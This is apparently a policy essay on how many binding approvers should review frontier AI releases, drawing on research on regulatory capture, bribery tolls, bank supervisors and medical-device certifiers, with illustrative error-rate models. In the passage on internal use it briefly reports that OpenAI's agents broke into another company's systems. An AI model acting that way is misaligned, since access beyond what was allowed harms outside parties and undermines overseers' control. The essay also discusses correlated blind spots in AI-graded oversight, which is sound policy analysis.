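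Laffont thinks Shleifer and Vishny's reasoning can mislead because it leaves out how a government would respond, for instance by rewarding regulators for honesty. The objection is fair for governments that control their agencies, but Shleifer and Vishny were mainly worried about governments that don't.

An approver that takes no bribes could still ask for computing power, early access to the next model or another month of tests in return for its approval. Each request could be reasonable on its own, but when several approvers each consider only their own benefit, they will ask for too much.

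### Truck checkpoints in Aceh

Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested the toll theory on the roads between the Indonesian province of Aceh and the city of Medan. Local surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips between November 2005 and July 2006. The drivers knew what the surveyors were doing, but as far as the researchers know, the officers thought they were ordinary assistants. The surveyors recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to soldiers, police and weigh-station staff. The payments averaged about $40 a trip, or 13% of its cost, which was more than the driver and assistant earned.

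A peace agreement had ended a 30-year civil war in August 2005, and Indonesia was withdrawing 31,690 of the 55,480 soldiers and police in Aceh. On one of the two roads, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 31 a trip to between two and three. Trucks on the same road still passed about 12 checkpoints in North Sumatra, which the withdrawal didn't affect. The researchers could therefore see how officers in North Sumatra reacted when most of the checkpoints in Aceh closed.

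If custom fixed the bribes, those in North Sumatra would stay the same when other checkpoints closed. If one boss set all the bribes, the remaining officers would raise theirs enough to recover everything the closed checkpoints had collected. If each officer acted alone, bribes would rise by less.

Olken and Barron estimated that 10% fewer checkpoints raised the average bribe at the remaining ones by about 5 to 8% (an elasticity of −0.54 to −0.81). All their main estimates ruled out no change in bribes, which is strong evidence that officers adjusted what they charged to the number of other checkpoints. The evidence that officers acted independently is weaker, because four of the six main estimates for individual checkpoints could not rule out that higher bribes made up for all the lost revenue.

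Removing checkpoints still made the trip cheaper. If every checkpoint responded at these rates, cutting the number on the whole road from about 43 to 15 would reduce the total toll by only about 20 to 40%.

In the data, bribes were also higher near the destination, where officers have more bargaining power. Once a driver has paid at every earlier checkpoint, the last officer can demand a share of the whole value of the trip. If bargaining splits the value equally, the last of two officers gets half, and the first gets half of what is left, or a quarter. The last approver to review an AI model would have a similar advantage, since the developer would already have spent time and money on every other review.

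The weigh stations on the same roads are an example of capture for release, in which bribes get overloaded trucks through. About 84% of trucks were more than 5% over the weight limit, but only 3% of those received a ticket, because the other drivers paid a bribe. Each road had two weigh stations, but the second inspection did little to stop overloaded trucks when both inspectors took bribes. Drivers of two thirds of the trucks within the limit also paid. At the checkpoints, officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 payments.

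The researchers relied on companies willing to take part, so the trips may not represent all traffic. Armed officers at a roadside are also very unlike a safety institute, so the effect sizes shouldn't be applied to AI. But the demands of AI gatekeepers could likewise depend on how many others there are and who comes last.

### The price of buying approvers

Capture is harder when a rival is also buying votes. In *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996), one side buys votes first, and its rival then has a last chance to buy some back. The first side can spend less by buying more votes than it needs.

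Suppose a lobby is competing for approvers' votes against a rival that will spend up to $12 million. The approvers have no opinion of their own and take the better offer, which could be a job or funding rather than cash. If two of three approvers must agree, a lobby that buys only two must pay each $12 million, because the rival can win by turning either one. If the lobby buys all three, the rival has to turn two, so $6 million each is enough and the total falls from $24 million to $18 million.

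| Rule | Cheapest way to secure a release | Cheapest way to secure a block |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvers, all must agree | $36 million | $12 million |
| Three approvers, two must agree | $18 million | $18 million |
| Five approvers, all must agree | $60 million | $12 million |
| Five approvers, four must agree | $30 million | $15 million |

Under unanimity, going from three approvers to five makes it much more expensive to buy a release, but buying a block costs the same. If nobody were bidding against the lobby, approvers without opinions would cost almost nothing under any of these rules, so adding more of them would give little financial protection. Adding honest approvers would give more, because they can't be bought. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) corrected one of the conditions in the original paper, but the correction doesn't affect this example.

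### How common capture is

The 5% in these examples is invented, and research on capture can't supply a better figure. Moss and Carpenter quote a 2006 review in which the economist Ernesto Dal Bó called evidence on capture's causes and consequences "scarce". They thought this was still broadly true when they wrote, though becoming less so.

Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is usually partial and that observers diagnose it too often. In a well-known case from 1927, the US radio regulator refused to open up more of the spectrum, supposedly to protect existing broadcasters. Moss and a colleague found essentially no evidence of that motive, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Moss and Carpenter suspect that regulation is rarely so distorted that the public would be better off without it.

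They also think companies now press for weaker regulation more often than for rules that keep out competitors. If AI companies do the same, capture for release is the more common threat, which favors having more approvers. Politicians can distort decisions too. Research on American mine safety found that political appointees had an effect on enforcement beyond that of the industry.

AI regulators may be easier to capture than regulators of most other industries. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to fast innovation, concentrated resources and companies that know far more than their regulators. According to research that Moss and Carpenter summarise, a regulator that deals with many industries is harder to capture. An office that reviews only frontier models would deal with just a few companies, so it could be easier to capture.

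### Rivals, shared staff and a common superior

Blocking one frontier model can send its customers to a competitor. When any one office can impose a block, the competitor has to persuade only that office. Amazon and several other companies contacted officials before the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5, but the public record doesn't show that any of them wanted a shutdown.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules against competitors in recent decades. It adds that large companies have often used existing regulatory structures to their advantage, and a veto over releases would be another such structure.

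Multiple approvers may be less independent than they appear if they recruit from the same few laboratories or depend on the same funders. Moss and Carpenter describe "cultural capture", in which regulators sincerely come to see the public interest as the industry does. They also describe experts whose profession an industry has influenced. Neither problem requires a corrupt deal, so dividing information between offices wouldn't prevent them.

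Some outside evaluators already depend on developers for access or money. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a similar problem for government institutes, which must work closely with companies while holding them to account. Institutes may find it easier to cooperate with companies if other agencies do the regulating, but a single agency with both jobs might write technically better rules. The United States has only partly separated the jobs, because the testing body, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

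Every federal body that has intervened in a release answers to the president. Requiring another federal office's consent would therefore give little protection against a president who wanted an unjustified release. It would give none against an unjustified block, because a president needs only one willing office to block a release. Elected leaders are supposed to set policy, so political direction is capture only when its purpose is private or partisan.

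Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how hard that is to establish. Rasser recounts that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after it sought limits on how the military used its models. A senior Pentagon official had publicly called its chief executive "a liar". Rasser says some people would call the June shutdown retaliation but that his argument doesn't depend on this, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether it was.

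### Who has seen the American framework

The administration discussed its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models with leading AI companies on 4 August 2026. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework asks for tests only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Ramkumar's sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. The sources also said companies and officials might disagree about what counts as state of the art.

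Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from these conversations. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

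A company that has read the framework can prepare for the tests and object to parts it dislikes, while a smaller competitor has to guess. Ramkumar reports that industry executives say skipping the voluntary review would be risky, so even a rule without legal force can be worth knowing in advance.

None of this proves capture. Officials had an ordinary reason to speak first to the companies the rules were most likely to affect. Most open-source developers would be exempt anyway, although the exemption is valuable to them and outsiders can't check the reasons for it. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires showing that a company deliberately moved the framework away from the public interest. Outsiders can't show that or rule it out without the text or a record of what companies asked for. Publishing both, apart from details that would help attackers, would reduce the big companies' advantage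 without adding another approver.

### Vetting by the executive, or no formal institution

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that letting an executive agency decide when a model is safe enough would probably lead to capture, politicised decisions and legal uncertainty. It expects such an agency to punish companies the administration dislikes, and considers the danger especially high for AI because models can produce expressive content.

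Rasser thinks this objection gets the problem backwards. In his view, one company's unvalidated claims decided a public matter in June because there was no formal institution, and he calls this "the very definition of capture". The review agency he proposes would have safeguards against capture.

Rasser goes too far in calling the episode capture. An official who acts on a company's unchecked warning may just be gullible or hasty, and nobody has shown that a company deliberately steered the decision towards its own interest. But he is right that the process was open to capture. A competitor with a misleading report could have influenced a decision the same way, because no rule required anyone to check the report or publish the reasons for acting on it.

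Cato agrees with much of this. It thinks FDA-style drug approval is a bad model for AI, but that the current informal process is in some ways worse, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds under a procedure set by Congress. Cato also wants Congress to pass rules limited to significant risks, with clear checks on the officials who apply them.

The remaining disagreement is over whether a new agency could resist pressure. Moss and Carpenter's evidence gives Rasser some support, because many of the defences they identify, such as public comment and judicial review, work best when an agency has to follow a formal procedure. The mine-safety research supports Cato's fear of political influence. If the president could instruct the new agency's leaders, it would answer to the president just as the Commerce Department does, whatever safeguards it had against industry.

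Much would also depend on what happened to the existing powers. If Congress created the agency but left Commerce's export controls as they are, anyone seeking an unjustified block could try two offices instead of one.

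## When can developers choose their approver or avoid approval?

A developer that can choose its approver does not need to capture one, because it can submit the model to whichever approver is most likely to accept it.

Suppose three approvers measure risk on the same scale, and refuse anything above 2, 5 and 9 respectively. If all must agree, the limit is 2. If any one suffices and developers know each approver's limit, the limit is 9, because developers can take any model the other two would refuse to the most lenient approver. Under this any-one rule, adding a fourth approver with a limit of 4 changes nothing, but adding one with a limit of 12 raises the overall limit to 12. An extra approver can therefore loosen the overall limit or leave it unchanged, but can't tighten it.

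The rule almost never blocks a safe model, but as the earlier error rates showed, it lets through many more dangerous models than unanimity does.

### Why a weak product may need a strict approver

A lenient approval is worth little if customers know that it is lenient. Lerner and Tirole (2006) start from this premise in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. The owner of a product picks a certifier, the certifier studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, and users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users.

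Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a simple model. A product is worth *a* + *b* + *c* to users, where *a* is the appeal everyone can see, *b* is hidden quality that only the certifier discovers, and *c* is any concession from the owner, such as a lower price. The certifier endorses the product if *a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the owner's profit and *α* is the weight the certifier gives it. A high *α* means the certifier is friendly to the owner. Users can't see *b*, but they can work out its average among the products this certifier would endorse.

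The table gives an example in which hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10 and there are no concessions. It shows the most lenient certifier that users would still believe.

| Visible appeal | Lowest hidden quality it passes | Average hidden quality of what it passes | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 100% |
| −2 | −6 | 2 | 80% |
| −4 | −2 | 4 | 60% |
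| −6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |

If the owner of the weakest product went to the certifier in the second row, users would expect a hidden quality of 2, which doesn't make up for a visible appeal of −6, so nobody would adopt the product. The owner has to accept a 60% risk of refusal to be believed. The owner could also cut the price by 2, which would move the product up to the third row. In the full model, owners of weaker products make larger concessions and choose stricter certifiers.

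Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards. Organisations friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, such as royalty-free licences. As the theory predicts, this link was stronger in fields with many such organisations, where owners had plenty of choice.

If the model applies to AI, an unknown start-up might seek out a strict evaluator, while a famous laboratory whose product is in high demand could use a lenient one. This would be a problem because the most capable AI systems attract the most customers and may also be the most dangerous.

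The model also assumes that users care about the quality being certified. A bank that buys a coding assistant will pay for evidence that the code works, but it has much less reason to pay for evidence that the assistant won't help a stranger make a toxin. Market pressure for strict certification should therefore be weakest for harms that fall on outsiders, which are the main reason for reviewing frontier models.

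Secret rejections weaken the pressure further. In *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013), rejected sellers move down a pecking order of certifiers, and certifiers may keep rejections secret, partly because applicants fear the stigma. Customers then can't tell whether a product passed on its first attempt or its third.

### Banks that changed supervisors

American banks choose between a national and a state charter, and the charter determines who supervises them. Because different kinds of bank choose different supervisors, simply comparing the supervisors' ratings would show little about how the supervisors themselves differ.

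Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by studying a rule that gave banks no choice of examiner. Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both rate a bank's soundness from 1 (best) to 5, under identical rules. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often.

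Banks became more cautious under federal examiners. They reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less. States whose examiners were more lenient than federal examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government rescue money. These state-level findings are correlations, but leniency towards a bank also predicted its later distress.

The researchers found no support for the idea that corruption, including the hope of a later job in banking, caused the gap. State examiners were more lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy, and partly because they lacked staff and money. An approver can evidently be lenient without being captured. The gap also widened when the local economy was weak, which is when a strict examination would have been most useful.

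Because of the rotation, this study measures how much supervisors differ, not whether banks exploit the difference. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) studies banks that changed supervisors by changing charter. Among national banks with a mediocre rating of 3, roughly two thirds of those that switched got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about a third of those that stayed. Among state banks with the same rating, about half of those that switched and about a third of those that stayed got a better one.

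Switching regulators improved banks' ratings by a large amount, even after Rezende accounted for the possibility that only healthier banks could switch, since regulators are supposed to turn away unsound ones. Rezende did this by using differences in supervisory fees that depended only on a bank's size, which gave some banks a reason to switch that was unrelated to their health. Banks that had switched also failed more often than others with the same rating, which suggests that the new ratings were too generous. However, banks that already had the top rating were less likely to keep it if they switched.

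Rezende's example is Colonial Bank, which changed regulators in 1997, 2003 and 2008. Its national regulator was preparing to downgrade it at the time of the last change, and Colonial failed in 2009. Most bank regulators are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, so they lose money when a bank leaves. In 2010 Congress made switching harder and abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had supervised Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States.

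A developer could also seek lenient reviewers within a single agency if it could influence which team reviewed its model. *Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) found that some individual bank examiners are consistently stricter than others, and that lenient ratings preceded more bad loans.

### Breast implants and Europe's certifiers

In the EU, manufacturers of riskier medical devices hire a "notified body", usually a private company designated by a national government, to certify their products. The EU has no central body that approves most devices, and a certificate from any notified body lets a manufacturer sell throughout the EU. This is mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the others' approvals. It replaces separate national requirements with an any-one rule, so manufacturers don't have to apply in every member state.

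The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under this system to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never examined the implants or PIP's business records during that period. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to examine devices or business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules.

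PIP is a weaker example of forum shopping than Colonial Bank, because the company deceived its certifier. Nothing shows that it chose TÜV Rheinland for being lenient, and a single government agency that announced its visits might have missed the fraud too. Journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph found more direct evidence in 2012, when they invented a hip implant with the flaws of a model already withdrawn from sale and found a notified body willing to certify it.

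The EU kept competing certifiers, called notified bodies, but tightened the rules for them and for the manufacturers that choose them. From 2013, the Commission pressed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and had joint European teams check the bodies. A 2017 regulation, which applied from May 2021, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. It also bars manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. The disclosure rule makes it harder for a rejected applicant to hide the refusal when applying to another body.

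The stricter system soon ran short of certifiers. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect. In 2023 the EU extended the compliance deadline for many older devices to 2027 or 2028 because it feared hospitals would run out of them.

### Private certifiers for frontier AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, would create a similar market for AI. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose one, which would audit them once a year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort, the law of compensation for injury, when customers misuse its models. The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

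Ball wants several certifiers for three reasons. A single regulator's rules tend to grow more complex and expensive, whereas a certifier with rivals has a reason to trim them. Competing certifiers could also try new methods, including AI systems that write tests or monitor compliance, and could specialise, for instance in open models. Defenders of America's dual banking system make similar claims, and add that a choice of regulators protects a bank from a tyrannical one. A similar choice could protect a developer from an official who wants to block its model for political reasons.

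The main safeguard against a race to the bottom is a collective penalty. If a certifier is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses its legal protection. Suppose a lax certifier saves each client $10 million a year, losing the protection would cost each client $500 million, and each client has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster that ends the certifier's licence. A lone client expects to lose $5 million a year, which is less than it saves, so it gains by using the lax certifier. With five clients, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 4.9% a year, so each expects to lose about $24.5 million and would do better to leave.

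That works only if developers believe the commission would act. Revoking the licence of a body that certified five leading laboratories would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. The EU's extension for medical devices shows how reluctant governments are to enforce rules when too many products depend on a few certifiers. The penalty also comes after the harm, as when Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision only after Washington Mutual had failed.

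The proposal has other protections, such as audits of the certifiers and possible limits on how many of their staff may come from the industry. It doesn't require certifiers to publish their refusals or developers to reveal earlier ones. The medical-device rules suggest that both requirements would be useful and easy to add.

The scheme is also voluntary, so a developer that fails every audit can still release its model, though it would be exposed to ordinary lawsuits. Ball presents this choice as a second kind of competition, between private certification and existing law.

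States differ on whether AI developers must use independent evaluators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) reports that Illinois has made outside evaluation mandatory, and that a Michigan bill at an earlier stage would do the same. Legislators in California and New York included this requirement in their bills but removed it before passage. In both states, as in a Massachusetts bill, a developer need only disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

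The EU's code of practice requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. A developer could use the second exception to avoid evaluation by offering terms no good evaluator would accept, although no such case is known. Where developers must hire an evaluator but can choose which one, the banking evidence is a reason to expect some to shop for a lenient one. Random assignment, which Anthropic has suggested, would prevent this.

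### States, countries and staggered releases

American state laws mostly don't let developers choose their regulator. A developer that sells nationwide has to satisfy every state whose law applies to it, so the strictest state sets the standard. This is one reason the industry and the White House want Congress to override state laws. CSIS reports that the administration has also created a task force to challenge state laws in court and has considered withholding federal money from states whose AI laws it finds burdensome.

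A federal law overriding state rules would replace the strictest state's standard with whatever Congress could agree on, which might be stricter or more lenient than today's patchwork. The override wouldn't create forum shopping by itself. Developers would start forum shopping if the law let them choose among evaluators or accepted a certificate from any one state.

A developer can avoid needing one country's approval by launching elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after its launch in the United States and Britain, and in 2024 Meta withheld image-reading versions of its Llama models from the EU. Those disputes were largely about data protection and regulatory uncertainty, not catastrophic risk, but they show that developers will launch first where the rules suit them.

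A staggered release can help a country with strict rules because its reviewers get to see how the model behaves elsewhere first. But the delay protects that country only from harms that happen where the user is. If a model can help with a cyberattack, withholding it from Europeans doesn't stop an American customer from using it to attack a European hospital.

Mutual recognition between the United States and the EU would save developers from repeating the same tests, but the more lenient side would then set the standard for both. It would be safer for each side to accept the other's test results but make its own decision. This would remove much of the duplication while keeping both vetoes.

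### Leaving approval altogether

A developer that dislikes every available approver may be able to avoid approval lawfully by keeping a model for its own use, developing it in another country, or publishing the weights under an exemption.

The exemption for open weights is the best documented of these routes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 Biden administration rule that put export controls on the weights of some advanced models but excluded any whose weights were public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, but its own framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly also exempts American open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights.

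Developers may publish weights to escape review, but this is only a prediction. They have other reasons to publish, such as winning users, and a model that was very expensive to train is a lot to give away to avoid a few weeks of tests. Publishing weights also can't be undone. According to the US government's NTIA, developers can't see what users do with published weights, and malicious users can remove the safeguards and share the modified model.

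Closing this route in one country might simply move users elsewhere. Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. That seems plausible for universities and small companies, which can't train such models themselves, but a review lasting a few weeks might not have the same effect as a ban.

Internal use is harder to observe. A rule that applies only to releases doesn't cover an unreleased model, even if thousands of copies work inside the company. Such a model can still harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Ball's proposal would leave developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, which gives them some reason to be careful, but it wouldn't require anyone to approve that use.

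Most of the evidence about development abroad is prediction and analogy. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, expect laboratories and data centres to be drawn to countries with rules that are cheaper to comply with. But they also describe how European countries, which long had looser rules for new drugs than the United States, moved towards the stricter American standard. Many observers now think European drug regulation is the stricter of the two.

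### What an approver has to be able to see

Approval works for drugs partly because companies can't easily avoid it. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a duty to test combined with a veto that depends on the results, and describe the conditions that support it.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule | Retraining or added tools can change the risk after a review |
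| Identifiable firms | Sponsors apply for patents and file the documents | A few known laboratories, but cheaper training could add many small ones |
| Tests that measure risk | Long experience with harms such as liver damage | Some possible harms that nobody has yet imagined |
| Visible testing | Companies register drugs before trials in people | Developers share test records unevenly |
| Visible development | Doctors and insurers avoid unlisted products | Computing providers can detect very large training runs, but perhaps not smaller ones |

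They conclude that frontier AI did not yet meet these conditions in 2024, though it might later. Even the FDA loses some leverage over a company once it approves a drug. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Drug companies keep cooperating because they will soon need approval for their next product. Frontier developers release models far more often than drug companies launch drugs, so an AI approver could have the same leverage, provided developers can't take their next model elsewhere.

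An added approver is more likely to make a developer avoid approval if the developer has a good alternative. Suppose an approved release is worth $100 million to a developer, and avoiding approval, perhaps by using the model only internally, is worth $60 million. Each review costs $10 million in fees and delay, each approver says yes 90% of the time, and a refused developer can still take the alternative. Applying is worthwhile if the $40 million difference, multiplied by the chance that every approver says yes, exceeds the total cost of the reviews.

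| Approvers, all must agree | Expected gain from applying, alternative worth $60m | Expected gain, alternative worth $30m | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36m | $63m | $10m |
| 2 | $32m | $57m | $20m |
| 3 | $29m | $51m | $30m |
| 4 | $26m | $46m | $40m |
| 5 | $24m | $41m | $50m |

With the better alternative, the developer accepts two approvers but not three, so adding a third means nobody reviews the model. If the alternative is worth only $30 million, the developer accepts four.

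Each unmet condition on Carpenter and Ezell's list gives developers more reason to avoid approval. If officials can't say when a changed model counts as a new one, a developer can call its next model an update, and each extra approver for new models gives it more reason to do so. Ball notes that developers already adjust their models almost weekly, and proposes that regulators oversee the whole company instead of each model. That would cover both updates and internal use, but not a company in another country.

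Development is the easiest of these conditions to improve, at least for the largest models. Carpenter and Ezell point out that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators may notice a run the developer hasn't reported. Requiring operators to report such runs would make it harder to conceal a model and wouldn't add another approver.

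## How many binding vetoes can a release process carry?

Given enough assumptions, we can calculate how many binding vetoes a release process can carry. The calculation below is illustrative because nobody has measured its inputs for AI. It can show what the answer depends on, but a government can't use it to decide how many approvers to appoint.

Suppose that 5% of the models developers submit are dangerous and that every approver must agree to a release. As in the earlier examples, each approver independently passes 20% of dangerous models and refuses 10% of safe ones. Let H be the harm of a wrong release divided by the harm of a wrong block. If H is 50, releasing one dangerous model does as much harm as blocking 50 safe ones.

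### When another veto pays

An extra approver affects only the models that all the others have passed. One approver passes 10 dangerous models and 855 safe ones out of 1,000 submissions. A second would stop 8 of those dangerous models and wrongly refuse 85.5 of the safe ones, so it is worth adding if H is above 85.5 ÷ 8, or about 11. A third would stop 1.6 of the two remaining dangerous models and refuse another 77 safe ones, so it is worth adding only if H is above 48.

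In general, the *n*th approver is worth adding if H is above 2.375 × 4.5^(*n*−1). Each approver passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, which divides the ratio of dangerous to safe models reaching the next approver by 4.5. The H needed to justify the next approver rises by the same factor.

The first row of the table uses these assumptions, and each of the others changes one of them.

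| Assumption | 2nd approver pays if H is above | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 11 | 48 | 216 | 974 |
| Approvers share blind spots about danger half the time | 21 | 96 | 433 | 1,948 |
| Each added review delays every model, at 5% of the cost of a wrong block | 17 | 79 | 373 | 1,755 |
| Each approver has a 5% chance of capture by someone who wants a block | 15 | 69 | 310 | 1,395 |
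| Each approver has a 5% chance of capture by someone who wants a release | 9 | 34 | 127 | 480 |
| Only 1% of submitted models are dangerous | 56 | 251 | 1,128 | 5,075 |

Shared blind spots double the thresholds because an extra approver catches half as many dangerous models but still refuses as many safe ones. This assumes that approvers make their mistakes about safe models independently. If they also shared those mistakes half the time, an extra approver would refuse half as many safe models too, and the thresholds would stay at 11, 48, 216 and 974.

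The risk of capture is a reason to have fewer vetoes if the party likely to capture a veto wants to block releases, and more if that party wants to force releases through.

Better approvers can help more than additional ones. If approvers err independently and each blocks 10% of safe models, two who each miss 10% of dangerous models would release 1% of the dangerous models and block 19% of the safe ones. Three who each miss 20% would release 0.8% and block 27%.

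The calculation also assumes that developers submit their models. A third approver makes things worse at any H if it drives a developer to avoid review altogether.

### Whether one refusal should be enough

A two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single approver, so it is better for any value of H. It is also better than requiring unanimous approval from two or three approvers when H is below 48.

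Both comparisons have the same threshold because the rules give different results only when two reviewers approve and one objects. Among models with that record, 48 are safe for every dangerous one. If a third reviewer costs little, requiring approval from both of two reviewers is never the best choice, because a two-of-three vote does better below the threshold of 48 and three vetoes do better above it.

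With five approvers, a four-of-five rule beats unanimity until H reaches 974.

Three approvals can also be too few. Among models that all three approvers have passed, about 1,731 are safe for every dangerous one. Someone who sets H above 1,731 should want the model held even after three approvals, or want more or better approvers before any release.

### What sets H

H depends on how much damage a wrong release would do and how likely that damage is. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require independent audits, counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suppose, again for illustration, that wrongly blocking a model costs $20 million.

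| Damage if things go wrong | Chance after a wrong release | H | Unanimous approvers that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| $1 billion | 100% | 50 | 3 |
| $100 billion | 10% | 500 | 4 |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 5,000 | 6 |

Catastrophic harm raises H even when it is unlikely, and irreversible harm raises it further. If H is 40 for a model on the developer's servers, two vetoes are worth having. If publishing the weights would make the expected harm ten times as large, four vetoes are worth having.

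The damage from a wrong block is just as disputable. Rasser argues that unpredictable shutdowns push customers and governments towards cheaper Chinese models, and that the spread of American AI matters at least as much as its technical lead. Anyone who accepts this will put the damage well above one developer's lost sales, and so will get a lower H.

Two people whose estimates of H differ by a factor of 100 will disagree by about three approvers, even if they agree on everything else. A gap that large is not unusual when one person is thinking of a data breach and the other of a pandemic.

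### Separate remits and independent tests

An approver with a separate remit may refuse a model only for the hazard that approver is assigned. Suppose three offices cover biology, hacking and loss of control. If a model is dangerous in only one of these ways, only one office is looking for the danger, so the model gets through 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% when all three judge everything. But each office also has fewer grounds for a mistaken refusal. If each refuses 3.5% of safe models, the three together block about 10% instead of 27%.

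At these rates, the three offices perform about as well as one general approver. They improve on one only if specialists are better at spotting their own hazard. Separate remits reduce wrong blocks, but a danger outside every office's remit may get through unexamined, and a developer that knows its model's one weakness has to capture only one office.

Independent tests deal with shared blind spots. If they worked perfectly, they would move the thresholds from the second row of the table back to the first. But they cost more, and under unanimity any random disagreement between the tests means more releases are wrongly blocked.

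Separate offices may still share blind spots if they all use AI models to grade the results. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. If approvers shared their judgement about danger 21% of the time, the thresholds would rise by about a quarter, much less than the doubling in the table. But the study tested language models judging other models' answers, and the judgements of human institutions could overlap more or less.

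The overlap may also be growing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. An office that graded its tests with the developer's own model could therefore miss what the developer missed.

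Agreement between approvers can't reveal the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that two checkers who agree may both be right or may both have made the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors. An oversight body could similarly give every approver a few models with known dangers and record which ones they all miss.

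### Stops that lapse unless someone confirms them

Suppose one office can stop a running model for 30 days, after which the model returns unless a second office confirms the stop. Acting alone, the first office would miss 20% of dangerous models and stop 10% of safe ones. If the second office errs at the same rates, independently of the first, only 1% of safe models would stay off the market after the 30 days, but 36% of dangerous ones would be running, because a model stays off only if both offices decide to stop it.

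Making stops expire also reduces the harm from a wrong block, which raises H. If a mistaken stop lasts one month instead of three and so does a third as much harm, H triples. That can justify an additional approver that would not have been worth having when stops were open-ended.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a power of this kind. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model by provisional order after preliminarily determining that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order would have to state the conditions that would end it.

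The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would run the hearing. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The department could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days, two and a half times as long as Fable 5 was, before anyone outside it had to agree.

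Experience with American emergency powers suggests that a time limit is weak when the official who imposed the measure can also renew it. A president can extend a national emergency with a signature. According to the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*, presidents routinely extend emergencies for years or decades, and for more than 40 years Congress ignored a requirement to vote periodically on whether to end them. The Fulcrum counts more than 50 emergencies in force at once. Easy renewal doesn't always lead to misuse, since the Brennan Center also reports that the powers have led to remarkably few abuses.

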